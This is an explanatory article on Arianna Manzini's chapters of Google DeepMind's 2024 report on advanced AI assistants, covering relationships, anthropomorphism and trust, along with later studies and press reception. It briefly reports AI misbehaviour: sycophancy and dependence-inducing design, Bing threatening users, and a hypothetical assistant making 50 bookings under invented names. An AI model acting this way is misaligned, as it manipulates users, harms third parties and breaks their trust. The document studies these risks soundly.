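# Arianna Manzini's contributions to "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" (2024)

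## When a relationship with an AI assistant is appropriate

In April 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, published "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants", a book-length report led by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling. By an advanced AI assistant, the report means an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Manzini is first author of the chapters on appropriate relationships and on trust, and a co-author of the chapter on why people see assistants as human-like.

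In Chapter 11, on relationships, Manzini and her five co-authors ask what a relationship between a person and an AI assistant must avoid to be morally acceptable. Later in 2024, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues presented a revised version, *The Code That Binds Us*, at an AI ethics conference. *The Code That Binds Us* keeps the chapter's four values and four risks, but it puts the features of the technology before the moral theory, answers one objection more fully and adds a list of limitations. In a few places, it also changes a word or two in ways that alter the claim.

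### A minimal standard

The chapter uses the word "relationship" rather than "interaction" because an assistant that converses, remembers and stays in use for months can leave its user with a sense of connection, even of commitment. People also interact with household appliances such as washing machines, but these rarely have that effect. The risks the chapter discusses begin with this sense of connection.

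Manzini and colleagues use "appropriate" in a deliberately weak sense. A relationship is appropriate if it violates none of a set of basic requirements, even if it isn't admirable. They chose this standard because people reasonably disagree about what they want from an assistant, and setting an ideal would mean deciding for them. They add in a footnote that calling a relationship appropriate leaves open whether anyone ought to promote such relationships. Because there is always a company behind the assistant, the requirements also apply to the company's design choices.

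"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" derives the requirements from four values found in human relationships. The first is benefit: a friendship need not be beneficial every day, but if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a presumptive case against it. Flourishing, a person's chance to grow into who they want to be, comes from virtue ethics, the tradition concerned with character. Autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, comes from medical ethics, and doctors respect it by asking for consent. Care comes from care ethics, which starts from the fact that everyone depends on other people's help. Care ethics holds that people should meet one another's needs, and it emphasizes the power that carers have over those they care for.

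Benefit and flourishing overlap, but Manzini and colleagues defend keeping both on practical grounds, because benefit draws attention to particular, short-term effects on a user's well-being and flourishing to their whole life over the long term. A designer can check for both even if philosophers show that they reduce to one thing.

Four features of assistants make these values harder to uphold. Assistants talk like people, over long periods and with a memory of earlier conversations. Repeated contact over time is also how human acquaintances usually become close. Assistants act on the user's behalf, with access to an inbox or a calendar, so the user gives up some control with each delegated task. They are general, which makes it hard to say which norms apply. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a young user who opens an AI tutor to learn coding and ends up confiding in it for emotional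 support. Finally, people come to depend on them deeply. The chapter lists this dependence alongside the other features, while the conference version moves it to the end and explains it as a result of agency and generality. An assistant that does many consequential things across many parts of life can disrupt all of them when it fails.

### Harm and flattery

The risk that corresponds to benefit is direct emotional or physical harm. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened and insulted users. Later that year, a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner recommended a recipe for chlorine gas. The chapter concedes that users often provoked such outputs on purpose, but it also cites the case of a man who ended his life after long exchanges with a chatbot about his fears for the environment. It recommends that developers test for toxic outputs before release, measure how accurate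 the assistant's advice is and how readily people follow it, find out whether some groups are harmed more than others, and keep monitoring after launch.

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" sets the aim of reducing known harms "to a minimum", but acknowledges in a footnote that this phrase is ambiguous. It could mean the least harm that engineers can technically achieve or the least that it is morally permissible to risk. A company could meet the first standard and still be wrong to release the product. The paper does not choose between the two, which weakens the recommendation where a developer would need it.

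A relationship with an AI assistant can put a user's flourishing at risk if the assistant makes no demands and never disagrees. The chapter quotes a user of Replika, a companion app made by the company Luka, who likes that a robot has no family or friends to deal with: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." Developers who optimise for engagement will tend to build such assistants on purpose. They may also do so by accident, because language models often repeat users' opinions back to them, which is known as sycophancy. The authors expect that users who are never contradicted will have less reason to examine their assumptions, and that those used to an accommodating assistant may start to expect the same of people or retreat from them.

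Manzini and colleagues also explain how this happens even when no one is being cynical. Developers train models on revealed preferences, meaning what users click on or rate highly, because these are much easier to measure than what users would want after careful, informed reflection. The recommendations here are mostly questions. How far should an assistant adapt to its user? Should it interrupt an adult after a long session, or let parents set a hard limit for a child? Should it serve present wants or long-term interests?

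The flourishing argument depends on the empirical claim that habits formed with a machine carry over to dealings with people. The conference paper acknowledges in its limitations that this effect could be beneficial, since assistants might accustom people to befriending those unlike themselves. Some later evidence favours the pessimistic view. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other humans and, through that, lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion or go without one. They corrected statistically for the dropouts, which helps with the first problem but does little to make up for the missing comparison group.

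### Emotional dependence and consent

Attachment to an assistant ranges from something like a child's fondness for a toy to cases where leaving becomes emotionally hard or impossible. The chapter calls the latter emotional dependence and discusses it together with autonomy, because someone could exploit the attachment to manipulate or coerce the user. People also exploit each other's attachments, but a human partner can be hurt, shamed or left, whereas an assistant has no feelings for the user to appeal to and is not deterred by disappointment or anger. Emotional dependence can also develop without anyone intending it, because users respond to human-like cues largely involuntarily.

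On the standard account in medical ethics, consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to consent, decides voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. Accepting terms of service at sign-up meets these conditions poorly. Many people do not read the terms, and those who do cannot foresee what they will use a general assistant for. The relationship may also change the beliefs and preferences that led them to agree to it. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" therefore calls for consent to continue over time, without asking users so often that they stop paying attention. It borrows the healthcare model of shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes knowledge of their own life and goals.

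The conference paper states that emotional dependence diminishes a user's ability to make free and informed decisions, whereas the chapter states only that it "could". The stronger wording is hard to reconcile with a footnote in both versions that defines voluntariness narrowly, as the absence of control by others. An attached user may judge badly, as people in love do, but if nobody exploits the attachment, then nobody else is in control. By that definition, the wrong lies in the exploitation, so "could" was the better word.

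"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" also recommends that developers avoid designing assistants to create dependence, for instance by having an assistant suggest that it missed the user, and that they test for unintended dependence. Therapists, who combine friendliness with professional distance, might serve as a model.

Researchers have since run tests of roughly this kind. In a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Loneliness and socialising with other people both fell very slightly over the month (a regression coefficient of −0.02 for each). The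 trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both declines.

Longer daily use was associated with more loneliness (0.03), less socialising (−0.05) and more emotional dependence (0.10, on a scale from 1 to 5). These effects are small, and participants chose how long to talk, so the trial cannot show that longer use caused the worse outcomes. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required. The result that fits the chapter least well is that, at equal usage time, users of the expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed (−0.11), although the advantage of voice faded with heavy use.

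A larger experiment comes closer to testing the mechanism behind the risks discussed in the chapter. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make its responses more or less relationship-seeking. In the experiment, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks, while 1,506 others had a single conversation. The researchers randomised the level of relationship-seeking, so they could measure its effects.

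Relationship-seeking models raised separation distress, which the study measured as sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 percentage points compared with relationship-avoiding ones. They made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04, not significant). People rated them 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding models in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Short-term ratings therefore overstated what people would later enjoy, much as Manzini and colleagues feared when they wrote about revealed preferences.

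Kirk and colleagues also found that some participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person showed this pattern. When the conversations also covered emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. This pattern is not a clinical diagnosis. The relationship-seeking models also moved people's view of the AI about 14 points toward "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and that view had formed by the end of the first week. Users click to agree at sign-up, before any of these changes occur.

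The result may not be specific to companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is a reason for caution in calling companions addictive, though people who habitually play word games do not grieve when the game ends.

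### When the service ends

Material dependence is reliance that makes an assistant hard to leave, regardless of how the user feels about it. The chapter gives the example of a visually impaired person who decides not to register for a programme that helps people get around cities, because the assistant already does this and seems likely to continue. If the developer then discontinues the assistant, the person has neither the assistant nor the programme, even though the decision was sensible when they made it. The developer created the conditions for that decision but suffers little of the resulting harm.

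Manzini and her co-authors argue that this imbalance of power gives developers a duty to their users. Doctors and therapists owe their clients a duty of care because those clients are vulnerable, and the co-authors think the moral considerations behind that duty plausibly extend to developers whose users depend on them for essential needs. They do not claim that the professional rules themselves apply. In their view, developers should reduce the harm if they must withdraw a service, learn from users what they need, and bring in experts. Developers should not try to meet needs they lack the competence to meet, as may easily be the case in mental health. The conference version adds that a friendly and highly personalised assistant leads users to expect loyalty, which strengthens the case for a lasting commitment by the developer.

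The chapter doesn't specify how much notice a developer must give, or whether the visually impaired user gets help with joining the programme late. Its other example shows why answers would be useful. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika without warning, after Italy's data protection authority had objected to the risks to minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost the feature too, and one said that their companion had "got a lobotomy". The duty of care allowed Luka to remove a feature that children could reach, but required it to consider the adult users first. The sudden removal suggests that the company gave them little thought.

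A larger case soon showed that Luka's users were not unusual. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company restored the old model as an option before scheduling its final shutdown for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Because ChatGPT is a general assistant, the case supports the chapter's warning that users can become attached to products that weren't designed to invite attachment.

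Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared the two episodes in 54,861 posts from Reddit forums. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent after the Replika change and from 20 to 33 percent after GPT-5 arrived. Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". OpenAI, unlike Luka, had announced its change in advance. The comparison cannot show whether this warning explains the smaller rise after GPT-5, because Replika sells intimacy and ChatGPT does not. People who post on such forums are also likely to be unusually heavy users.

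GPT-5 was reportedly less sycophantic than its predecessor. The chapter's argument about flourishing supports that change, but the change also hurt the people its argument about care is supposed to protect. The chapter treats the two risks separately and gives no rule for cases where reducing one causes the other. A gradual change with continued access to the old model looks like the obvious compromise, and OpenAI ended up with something like it only after the protests.

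Some users want more than that. In October 2026 a campaigner proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under a suitable licence and without its training data or methods. QbitAI (量子位) notes in its Chinese report on the campaign, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), that OpenAI would then not have to run the model. OpenAI would also lose control over how the model behaves towards people, so the duty of care gives reasons both for and against the release.

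### Values borrowed from people

Manzini and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. They apply values from human relationships to something that, on their working assumption, has no experiences. An assistant can act as if it cares, but if caring involves concern for another's well-being, it cannot care. Nor can it flourish or benefit. In the chapter, they put this objection in a footnote and reply that the analogy is still useful. In their paper, they move it into the main text and answer it better, arguing that many valuable human relationships, such as that between parent and child, are not fully reciprocal, and that several of the risks arise precisely because assistants differ from people.

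The answer works because the argument depends less on reciprocity than it seems to. Benefit, flourishing and autonomy, as Manzini and her co-authors use them, describe what happens to the user, and a one-sided relationship can damage all three. Care does require someone who cares, and they give that role to the developer. This is the weakest part of the analogy. In the tradition they draw on, caring well means knowing a particular person and their situation, but a company with millions of users knows most of them as data. Participatory research can show it what groups of users need, which is useful but much less than care ethics requires. The limitations section of the conference version adds that some people turn to an assistant because it is not human, so the values of human company may be the wrong standard for it.

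A different criticism is that the four values are too general. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025), whose many co-authors include Gabriel, argues that norms depend on the social role. Earp and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot declines to discuss personal matters and advises the user to look for other resources. This response would be a serious fault in a mental health screener in a wellness app, but it might be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor. Earp and colleagues sort the norms by four functions that relationships serve (care, transaction, hierarchy and mating) and count the work of Manzini and her co-authors among studies of a single role, that of assistant.

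That criticism is only partly fair. The chapter says repeatedly that context decides how much each value matters, and the assistant it describes shifts between the roles of adviser, tutor and confidant. But it gives no method for deciding what context requires, and a theory of roles does. Such a theory has difficulty with the young coder who starts confiding in the tutor, because the role has changed mid-conversation and perhaps only one party has noticed. General values are most useful in that situation, as a minimum standard. A maths tutor may refuse to act as a counsellor, but a vague suggestion to look elsewhere is a poor way to treat someone who has just said that they have nobody.

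For *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 432 American adults about seven kinds of relationship, from co-workers to romantic partners. They described each relationship as either between two humans or between a human and a superintelligent AI ten years from now. Participants often resisted applying norms of care and romance to the AI versions. They also wanted the human to have equal or greater authority in nearly every role, even when a human student had an AI teacher. No human-AI relationship matched its human counterpart on every norm, so applying human norms to AI unchanged would go against what people expect. However, participants were judging an imagined AI, and people who already confide in a real one may think differently.

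### Protection and paternalism

The chapter is written to avoid telling adults how to live. According to it, assistants should support personal growth only if users wish it, and should not override users' own idea of their interests. But it also raises the question of whether assistants should put users' long-term well-being ahead of their present wants. Doing so would require someone to decide what long-term well-being consists of for a stranger.

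China has tried a firmer approach. On 10 April 2026, five government bodies issued interim measures that forbid human-like AI services from inducing emotional dependence in ways that harm users' real relationships. The measures ban virtual partners and relatives outright only for minors, according to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a feature on people who lost their AI companions. But when the measures took effect on 15 July, the assistants Doubao and Qwen dropped their companion features altogether.

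Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes two of the adults affected. Li, a postgraduate, once talked to her companion for more than five hours a day and credits it with pulling her out of self-doubt. Chen modelled hers on an ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She found that it made her cling harder to the past, but she would pay to have the companion back. The chapter's test of whether a relationship's burdens consistently outweigh its benefits could, in principle, distinguish these cases, whereas switching the feature off for everyone treats them alike.

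In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the Chinese measures with laws in New York and California, and finds that the American approach lets users decide what form such relationships take and intervenes only in extreme dangers such as suicide. China's approach starts from the user's vulnerability. The chapter starts there too, but it rules out design intended to create dependence. That would not imply that a company should delete the companions people already have, though a company that did so would owe those people something. Qwen shut its feature down at once. Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, though many doubted that the characters would survive the move. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should also offer ways to save memories and to mourn.

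## How human-like design shapes trust, and when trust is justified

People who grieve for a discontinued chatbot had come to see it, at least partly, as a person. *Anthropomorphism* (Akbulut, Rieser and colleagues, 2024), Chapter 10 of the report, explains why this happens so easily and what harm can follow. Manzini is one of the chapter's five authors, who presented a conference version, *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), later that year. She is also first author of Chapter 12, which examines when users are right to trust an assistant.

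### Why machines seem human

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that isn't human. According to the psychological theory that Akbulut and colleagues adopt, people do this largely without choosing to. They know more about humans than about anything else, so when something seems human-like in some way, they fill in the rest from what they know about people. The tendency is stronger when people want to explain behaviour they don't understand, or when they want company. The chapter cites an experiment in which people who had just become more aware of their loneliness saw robots as more human-like. In experiments from 1994, people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, although they knew they were dealing with machines.

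The chapter concludes that people "readily assume" that such things have beliefs and emotions. *All Too Human?* claims only that people "may assume" this, which is safer because someone can be polite to a machine without believing that it feels anything.

The chapter lists 19 human-like features in three groups. The first is what a system says about itself, such as "I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger". The second is what it says about its relationship with the user, such as "You're my best friend". The third is outward appearance, which includes a face, a name like Alexa or a realistic voice like Siri's. Developers choose some of these features, but others come from training on human-written text. About a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contain remarks that would be anthropomorphic coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

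Akbulut and colleagues stress that these features are not all harmful. One of them is remembering what a user said earlier, and an assistant that couldn't do this would be much less useful. Developers therefore have to decide which features are worth their risks rather than remove them all.

### From cues to harm

The chapter argues that human-like design can lead to harm through trust and emotional attachment. It objects to developers encouraging trust based on a feeling of closeness, but not to trust that matches what a system can do. A user who feels close to an assistant may tell it things they would normally tell only a friend, and sympathetic replies encourage them to share more. Emotional attachment also gives the assistant and the company behind it influence over the user's beliefs and moods.

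Manipulation and loss of privacy are the most obvious results. Users may also rely on incorrect medical, legal or mental health advice from the assistant, perhaps in a crisis. They may feel betrayed when an assistant they saw as a friend suddenly produces nonsense. Some come to feel responsible for the assistant's well-being and give up time and effort to meet needs it doesn't have.

The chapter also describes speculative harms to society. People might come to prefer machines to each other and end up lonelier, or their beliefs might drift apart because every assistant agrees with its own user. The line between human and human-like might also blur. Akbulut and colleagues call these risks hypothetical and say they can't guide development on their own. The chapter supports these concerns by comparing assistants with smartphones, which also changed social life. The conference version drops the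 comparison, but this loses little because the history of smartphones can't show which changes assistants will bring.

The first remedy is for an assistant to disclose that it is an AI. The chapter cites a study in which people were less willing to endorse health messages labeled as AI-written. That supports disclosure as a protection against persuasion, but not against attachment. The people in the 1994 experiments knew they were using computers, and Chapter 12 acknowledges that users bond with systems they know to be machines. The chapter also makes a better argument for disclosure, that users can't decide freely how to deal with something if they don't know what it is.

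Akbulut and colleagues also want developers to test assistants in a closed environment before release. They recommend observing users as well as questioning them, because people may not notice that they rely on a system too much. If a friendly manner leads users to overshare, the developer can add privacy protections. If it could make them dependent, the developer may need a way to refer people in distress to human professionals. Even a short delay before advice appears can prompt users to think for themselves. Drawing on the case of Replika, the chapter recommends that developers who have to change an assistant after release explain why and involve users in making it less human-like.

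### Measuring human-likeness and its effect on trust

Few tests of human-like behaviour existed when the chapter appeared. Three of its authors then helped build one, AnthroBench, which Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. It covers 14 behaviours and keeps the chapter's distinction between statements about the system and statements about the relationship. It leaves out appearance because it evaluates only text.

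A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four systems, on subjects ranging from friendship to planning a trip. Three models judged whether each reply showed each behaviour, except for first-person pronouns, which the researchers counted. The four systems behaved much alike. Validating the user and saying "I" were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every system's messages. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so single-question tests would miss much of what users encounter.

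To check that these behaviours make a system seem more human-like, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that showed either many of the behaviours or few. Participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. The systems in the main test (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) all date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026, although anyone can run the test on newer ones. AnthroBench measures perceived human-likeness, but not whether people trust a system more because it seems human.

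*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tests that link and cites *All Too Human?* among the works that assume it. In the main experiment, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects. The most human-like version had a human name, a warm tone and varying response times, and people rated it 0.39 points more human-like than the plainest version on a five-point scale. Each participant then received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to the AI. The AI received three times that amount and could return any part of it.

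People sent the two versions almost exactly the same amount (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2. Participants did send more messages to the human-like version. The game made it hard for warmth to raise trust, because participants had been told that the AI would try to maximise its own points. But self-reported trust didn't rise overall either, which makes the result more convincing. The averages may hide differences between countries. Human-like design seemed to raise reported trust in Brazil, while one version lowered it in Japan. These differences are tentative, because only about 100 people used each version in each country.

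This is good evidence against the idea that human-like design raises trust immediately and everywhere. It is weaker evidence about the chapter's own mechanism, in which closeness builds over repeated conversations about personal matters, because the participants had only one conversation, often about something like food.

In an earlier experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, telling people that they would be talking to a chatbot didn't stop most of them from finding it human-like. Of the 1,100 participants, drawn from ten countries, 68 percent afterwards called it at least somewhat human-like and 75 percent rated it as conscious. The rating scale may have suggested the idea of consciousness, since fewer than 0.5 percent brought it up when they described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not.

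In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) found that companion-like behaviour can even reduce trust. They generated 2,240 conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot, then showed them to 628 Americans and to 3,646 people in four countries. Readers liked and trusted the chatbot less when it did things like validating the user or claiming a personal bond. But they were reading someone else's conversation, and might have welcomed the same affection if it had been directed at them.

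### Trust, reliance and confidence

These experiments measure whether people trust an assistant. Chapter 12 addresses whether they should, and *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), written for a conference that June, develops the argument further. The paper distinguishes trust from reliance and confidence. A commuter relies on a train because it has usually been on time, without considering motives. Trust includes an expectation about the other party's motives or commitments, so the other party can betray it. A patient who knows nothing of a doctor's motives may still have confidence in them, because professional rules and the law make good treatment likely. People who have more evidence have less need to trust.

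Some philosophers therefore consider trust in AI a category error. In their view, people can rely on a machine but can't trust it, because it has no motives or commitments. Chapter 12 replies that trust in a machine can derive from trust in the people who designed or checked it, and that users may experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know the machine isn't a moral agent. In the conference paper, Manzini and colleagues add that reliance suits predictable things, whereas AI systems are opaque and choose many of their own steps. Users therefore face uncertainty, which is part of trust.

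None of this shows that a machine can deserve trust in the philosophers' sense. The first reply shifts the trust to people, and nobody disputed that people can deserve it. The second shows that users do trust machines, but a critic can say they are mistaken to do so. Uncertainty isn't enough for trust either, since a farmer who plants without knowing whether it will rain isn't trusting the clouds. The paper concedes in footnotes that the uncertainty has a different source in human relationships, and that an AI system can't truly betray anyone.

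The rest of the argument holds even if the critics are right on this point. It requires only that users act on expectations about assistants, that these expectations can be wrong, and that a developer can be at fault when they are. The chapter also acknowledges the critics' useful warning that talk of trustworthy machines can distract from the people who build them.

The chapter's standard is "well-calibrated" trust, which matches what the assistant and its developer can do and are committed to doing. The conference paper replaces this with "justified" trust. In a footnote, Manzini and colleagues explain that "justified" could mean trust in someone who really is trustworthy, or trust for which the user has good evidence. They choose the evidence-based meaning because users have nothing else to go on. In their view, good evidence makes trust reasonable but not obligatory. Yet when they list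 their conditions later in the paper, they call trust justified if the trustee actually is trustworthy. When a company conceals something, trust may be justified only in the evidence-based sense, because a user can have good reasons to trust an assistant that isn't trustworthy.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite this account to explain why their participants didn't trust the human-like chatbot more. They suggest that participants didn't find it more competent or better aligned with their goals. That may be correct, but the account is about when people should trust, and it gives no reason to expect that people will follow it.

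### Four kinds of trust in one booking

According to Manzini and colleagues, an assistant is trustworthy if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user's values and interests. Its developer needs the skill to build such an assistant and the motives to align it with users. A user can therefore have competence trust or alignment trust in either the assistant or its developer, and one of these four kinds of trust can be justified when another is not. The chapter discusses competence trust only in relation to the assistant, while the paper also considers the developer's competence, which Manzini and colleagues say the literature often neglects.

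Both versions give the example of a user who thinks of their assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit them, when the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. If the assistant never gets a date wrong and the developer keeps passport and card details safe, competence trust in both is justified. Alignment trust in the developer is not, because the payments give it a reason to act against the user's interests. Alignment trust in the assistant is also unjustified, because the developer built the preference into it. Checking only whether the assistant does what its developer intended would not reveal this problem.

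The authors want evidence from the assistant's design, from the developer's practices and from outside governance. They don't assign particular measures to each of the four kinds of trust, but for the booking assistant the evidence might look like this:

| Kind of trust | Design | Organisational practice | Outside governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, assistant | Trials with users show correct dates, prices and payments | Public documentation gives error rates and unsuitable uses | Auditors repeat the trials |
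| Alignment, assistant | Tests show that payments from hotels don't affect the choice | The developer publishes what the assistant optimises for | Auditors compare bookings with users' stated preferences |
| Competence, developer | Evaluations continue throughout development and after release | A team independent of the product's builders looks for faults, and secure systems protect personal data | A standards body certifies testing and security |
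| Alignment, developer | The assistant marks paid offers | The developer names its commercial partners, and an internal review body checks the deals | Regulators verify the disclosures, and users can seek redress |

If a developer disclosed the payments, its users could trust the assistant with the dates and choose the hotel themselves, but the developer would still not deserve alignment trust.

Manzini and colleagues argue that no single level of safeguards is enough to justify trust. Good design is insufficient because large models sometimes behave in ways nobody predicted, and developers can't foresee every use, especially once assistants start interacting with each other. Users also can't tell from the product what a company does with their personal data. Organisational practices help with that, but companies have competing goals and keep some information secret. Companies can also improve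 their reputation immediately by signing a voluntary commitment, and often face few consequences if they break it.

Outside governance is meant to close these gaps, but it depends on evidence that developers produce, and it can be hard to establish who is responsible. If one company builds the model and another builds the booking service, the model developer may not know about the payments, and the booking company may not have full access to the model.

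Few people will read an audit before using an assistant to book a holiday. The paper acknowledges that audits are often written for regulators and experts, and that someone has to explain them to the public. Most users would learn only that an independent body had approved the assistant, which by the paper's definitions gives them confidence more than trust. The paper accepts that evidence reduces the need for trust, but holds that some uncertainty will always remain.

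### Two rival accounts

In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue that we should stop using the word "trust" for voice assistants. They begin with an American couple who sued Google after Google Maps took them through a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them. They argue that trust requires a trustee that can take on a commitment, which a voice assistant can't do. Instead, they think people should ask how reliable each component is, such as how well the assistant recognises speech in a noisy room. They say people still talk about trust because voice assistants do so many things that users can't say exactly what they rely on them for, because designers make the assistants sociable, and because the assistants usually answer without indicating how certain the answer is.

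This explanation fits well with Chapter 10, and both sides agree that the machine has no commitments. But the booking assistant is difficult for an account based on reliability. It could favour hotels that pay every time while every component worked as designed. The user's complaint would be against the company, and Stamatiou and Karakonstantis set aside trust in organisations.

Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, keep the idea of trustworthy AI but model it on trustworthy institutions. A system must be competent and respond to the morally relevant facts of the situation, and there must be public evidence of both. They apply this only to systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm. If a bank used such a system to assess loans, for example, the bank would be the user, so aligning the system with the user's interests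 would do nothing for the applicant, whereas making it respond to morally relevant facts would. Manzini and colleagues admit that serving a user's interests can harm others, and leave open whose interests should count.

The two accounts also differ on whether trustworthiness requires public evidence. If a careful developer builds an excellent assistant but publishes nothing about it, the assistant is trustworthy on Manzini and her co-authors' account, but users have little reason to believe that it is. Under the definition that Purves and colleagues propose, a system without public evidence is not trustworthy. This definition gives developers a stronger reason to publish evidence, but it doesn't cover an assistant that books holidays.

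## How the work was received and what became of it at Google DeepMind

Chapter 12 recommends that developers provide public evidence that they deserve trust. Google DeepMind develops assistants, so this standard also applies to its own use of the report. The chapters on relationships and human-like design were soon read outside the company, and their authors continued to research these subjects. There is much less public evidence that the chapters changed Google's products.

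### Press coverage and academic use

The Decoder's *Google DeepMind researchers call for limits on AI that mimics humans* emphasized emotional attachment most. According to the article, people could form an "inappropriately close bond" with assistants, which might leave them disoriented and less autonomous. One subheading, "AI should not be humanized", went further than Akbulut and colleagues, who wanted to keep the useful human-like features. The article's text mentions restrictions only as one possible measure, so people who read only the headings would have seen a firmer recommendation than the report made.

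Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet that covers technology and democracy, published a longer treatment on 7 July 2024. In *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, the outlet's chief executive, Justin Hendrix (2024), interviewed Gabriel, the report's lead author, and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who worked on the chapter about relationships. The timing was awkward for Google. On 14 May, a few weeks after the report came out, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had spoken at the company's annual product event about agents that could plan, remember and act for users, starting with shopping.

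The report holds that alignment, the problem of making an assistant act on the right values and interests, concerns four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. Vallor illustrated this view with a dinner reservation. A user asks for a quiet restaurant, and the assistant makes 50 bookings under invented names so the other tables stay empty. This gives the user what they wanted at the expense of the restaurant and its other customers, and it would count as aligned behavior if alignment concerned only the user.

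Hendrix brought up the Replika user who liked being in control, and said it does him good when his wife gives him a look for saying something foolish. Vallor asked what would happen if an assistant had a dial for this sort of friction. She thought users would turn it up just enough to keep the conversation interesting and would avoid disagreement that hurts, although people often learn from it. This is a problem for the most obvious remedy for sycophancy, letting users choose how critical their assistant should be. It is also a problem for the chapter's position that assistants should not override users' own idea of their interests, because if users can't be relied on to set the dial well, someone at the company has to set it for them.

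Vallor also extended the value of care beyond the chapter's argument about developers. An assistant might make someone so capable that they no longer feel any need to help other people. The loss is that the user stops giving care, and a developer can't make up for that by treating its users well.

Gabriel called anthropomorphism "a gateway question" because it leads to so many others. He said that assistants should always disclose that they are AI, but that if people want human-like agents, someone will probably build them. He was concerned with whether a company would deserve the trust that users then placed in it, and whether it would keep supporting people who had become attached. He added that the early evidence on Replika did not show that such bonds were necessarily harmful. He also repeated a point from Joel Lehman, another contributor to the chapter, that an assistant could be endlessly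 patient with someone who has dementia. Gabriel stopped short of calling for limits, but his prediction that someone will build human-like companions leaves open whether Google should.

The Decoder summarised the report and Hendrix interviewed two of its authors, so neither piece is an independent review. Manzini's name doesn't come up in the interview, although she is first author of the chapter it discusses at greatest length. Praise or criticism of the whole report is therefore a poor guide to what people thought of her part in it.

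Some academics have used the report as a catalogue of risks. The AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery of MIT and his colleagues launched in August 2024, collects entries from it and dozens of other earlier classifications. Its inclusion shows that the report described its risks clearly enough for others to sort them, but not that the risks are real. Other academics, including Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, have tested the report's claims.

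### A company writing about its own products

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" acknowledges that its recommendations go beyond what companies usually accept. Hendrix read out a passage to this effect, which contrasts the duties assistants may create with firms' fiduciary duties to shareholders. He asked whether the industry, or even the current form of capitalism, was set up to deploy such a technology.

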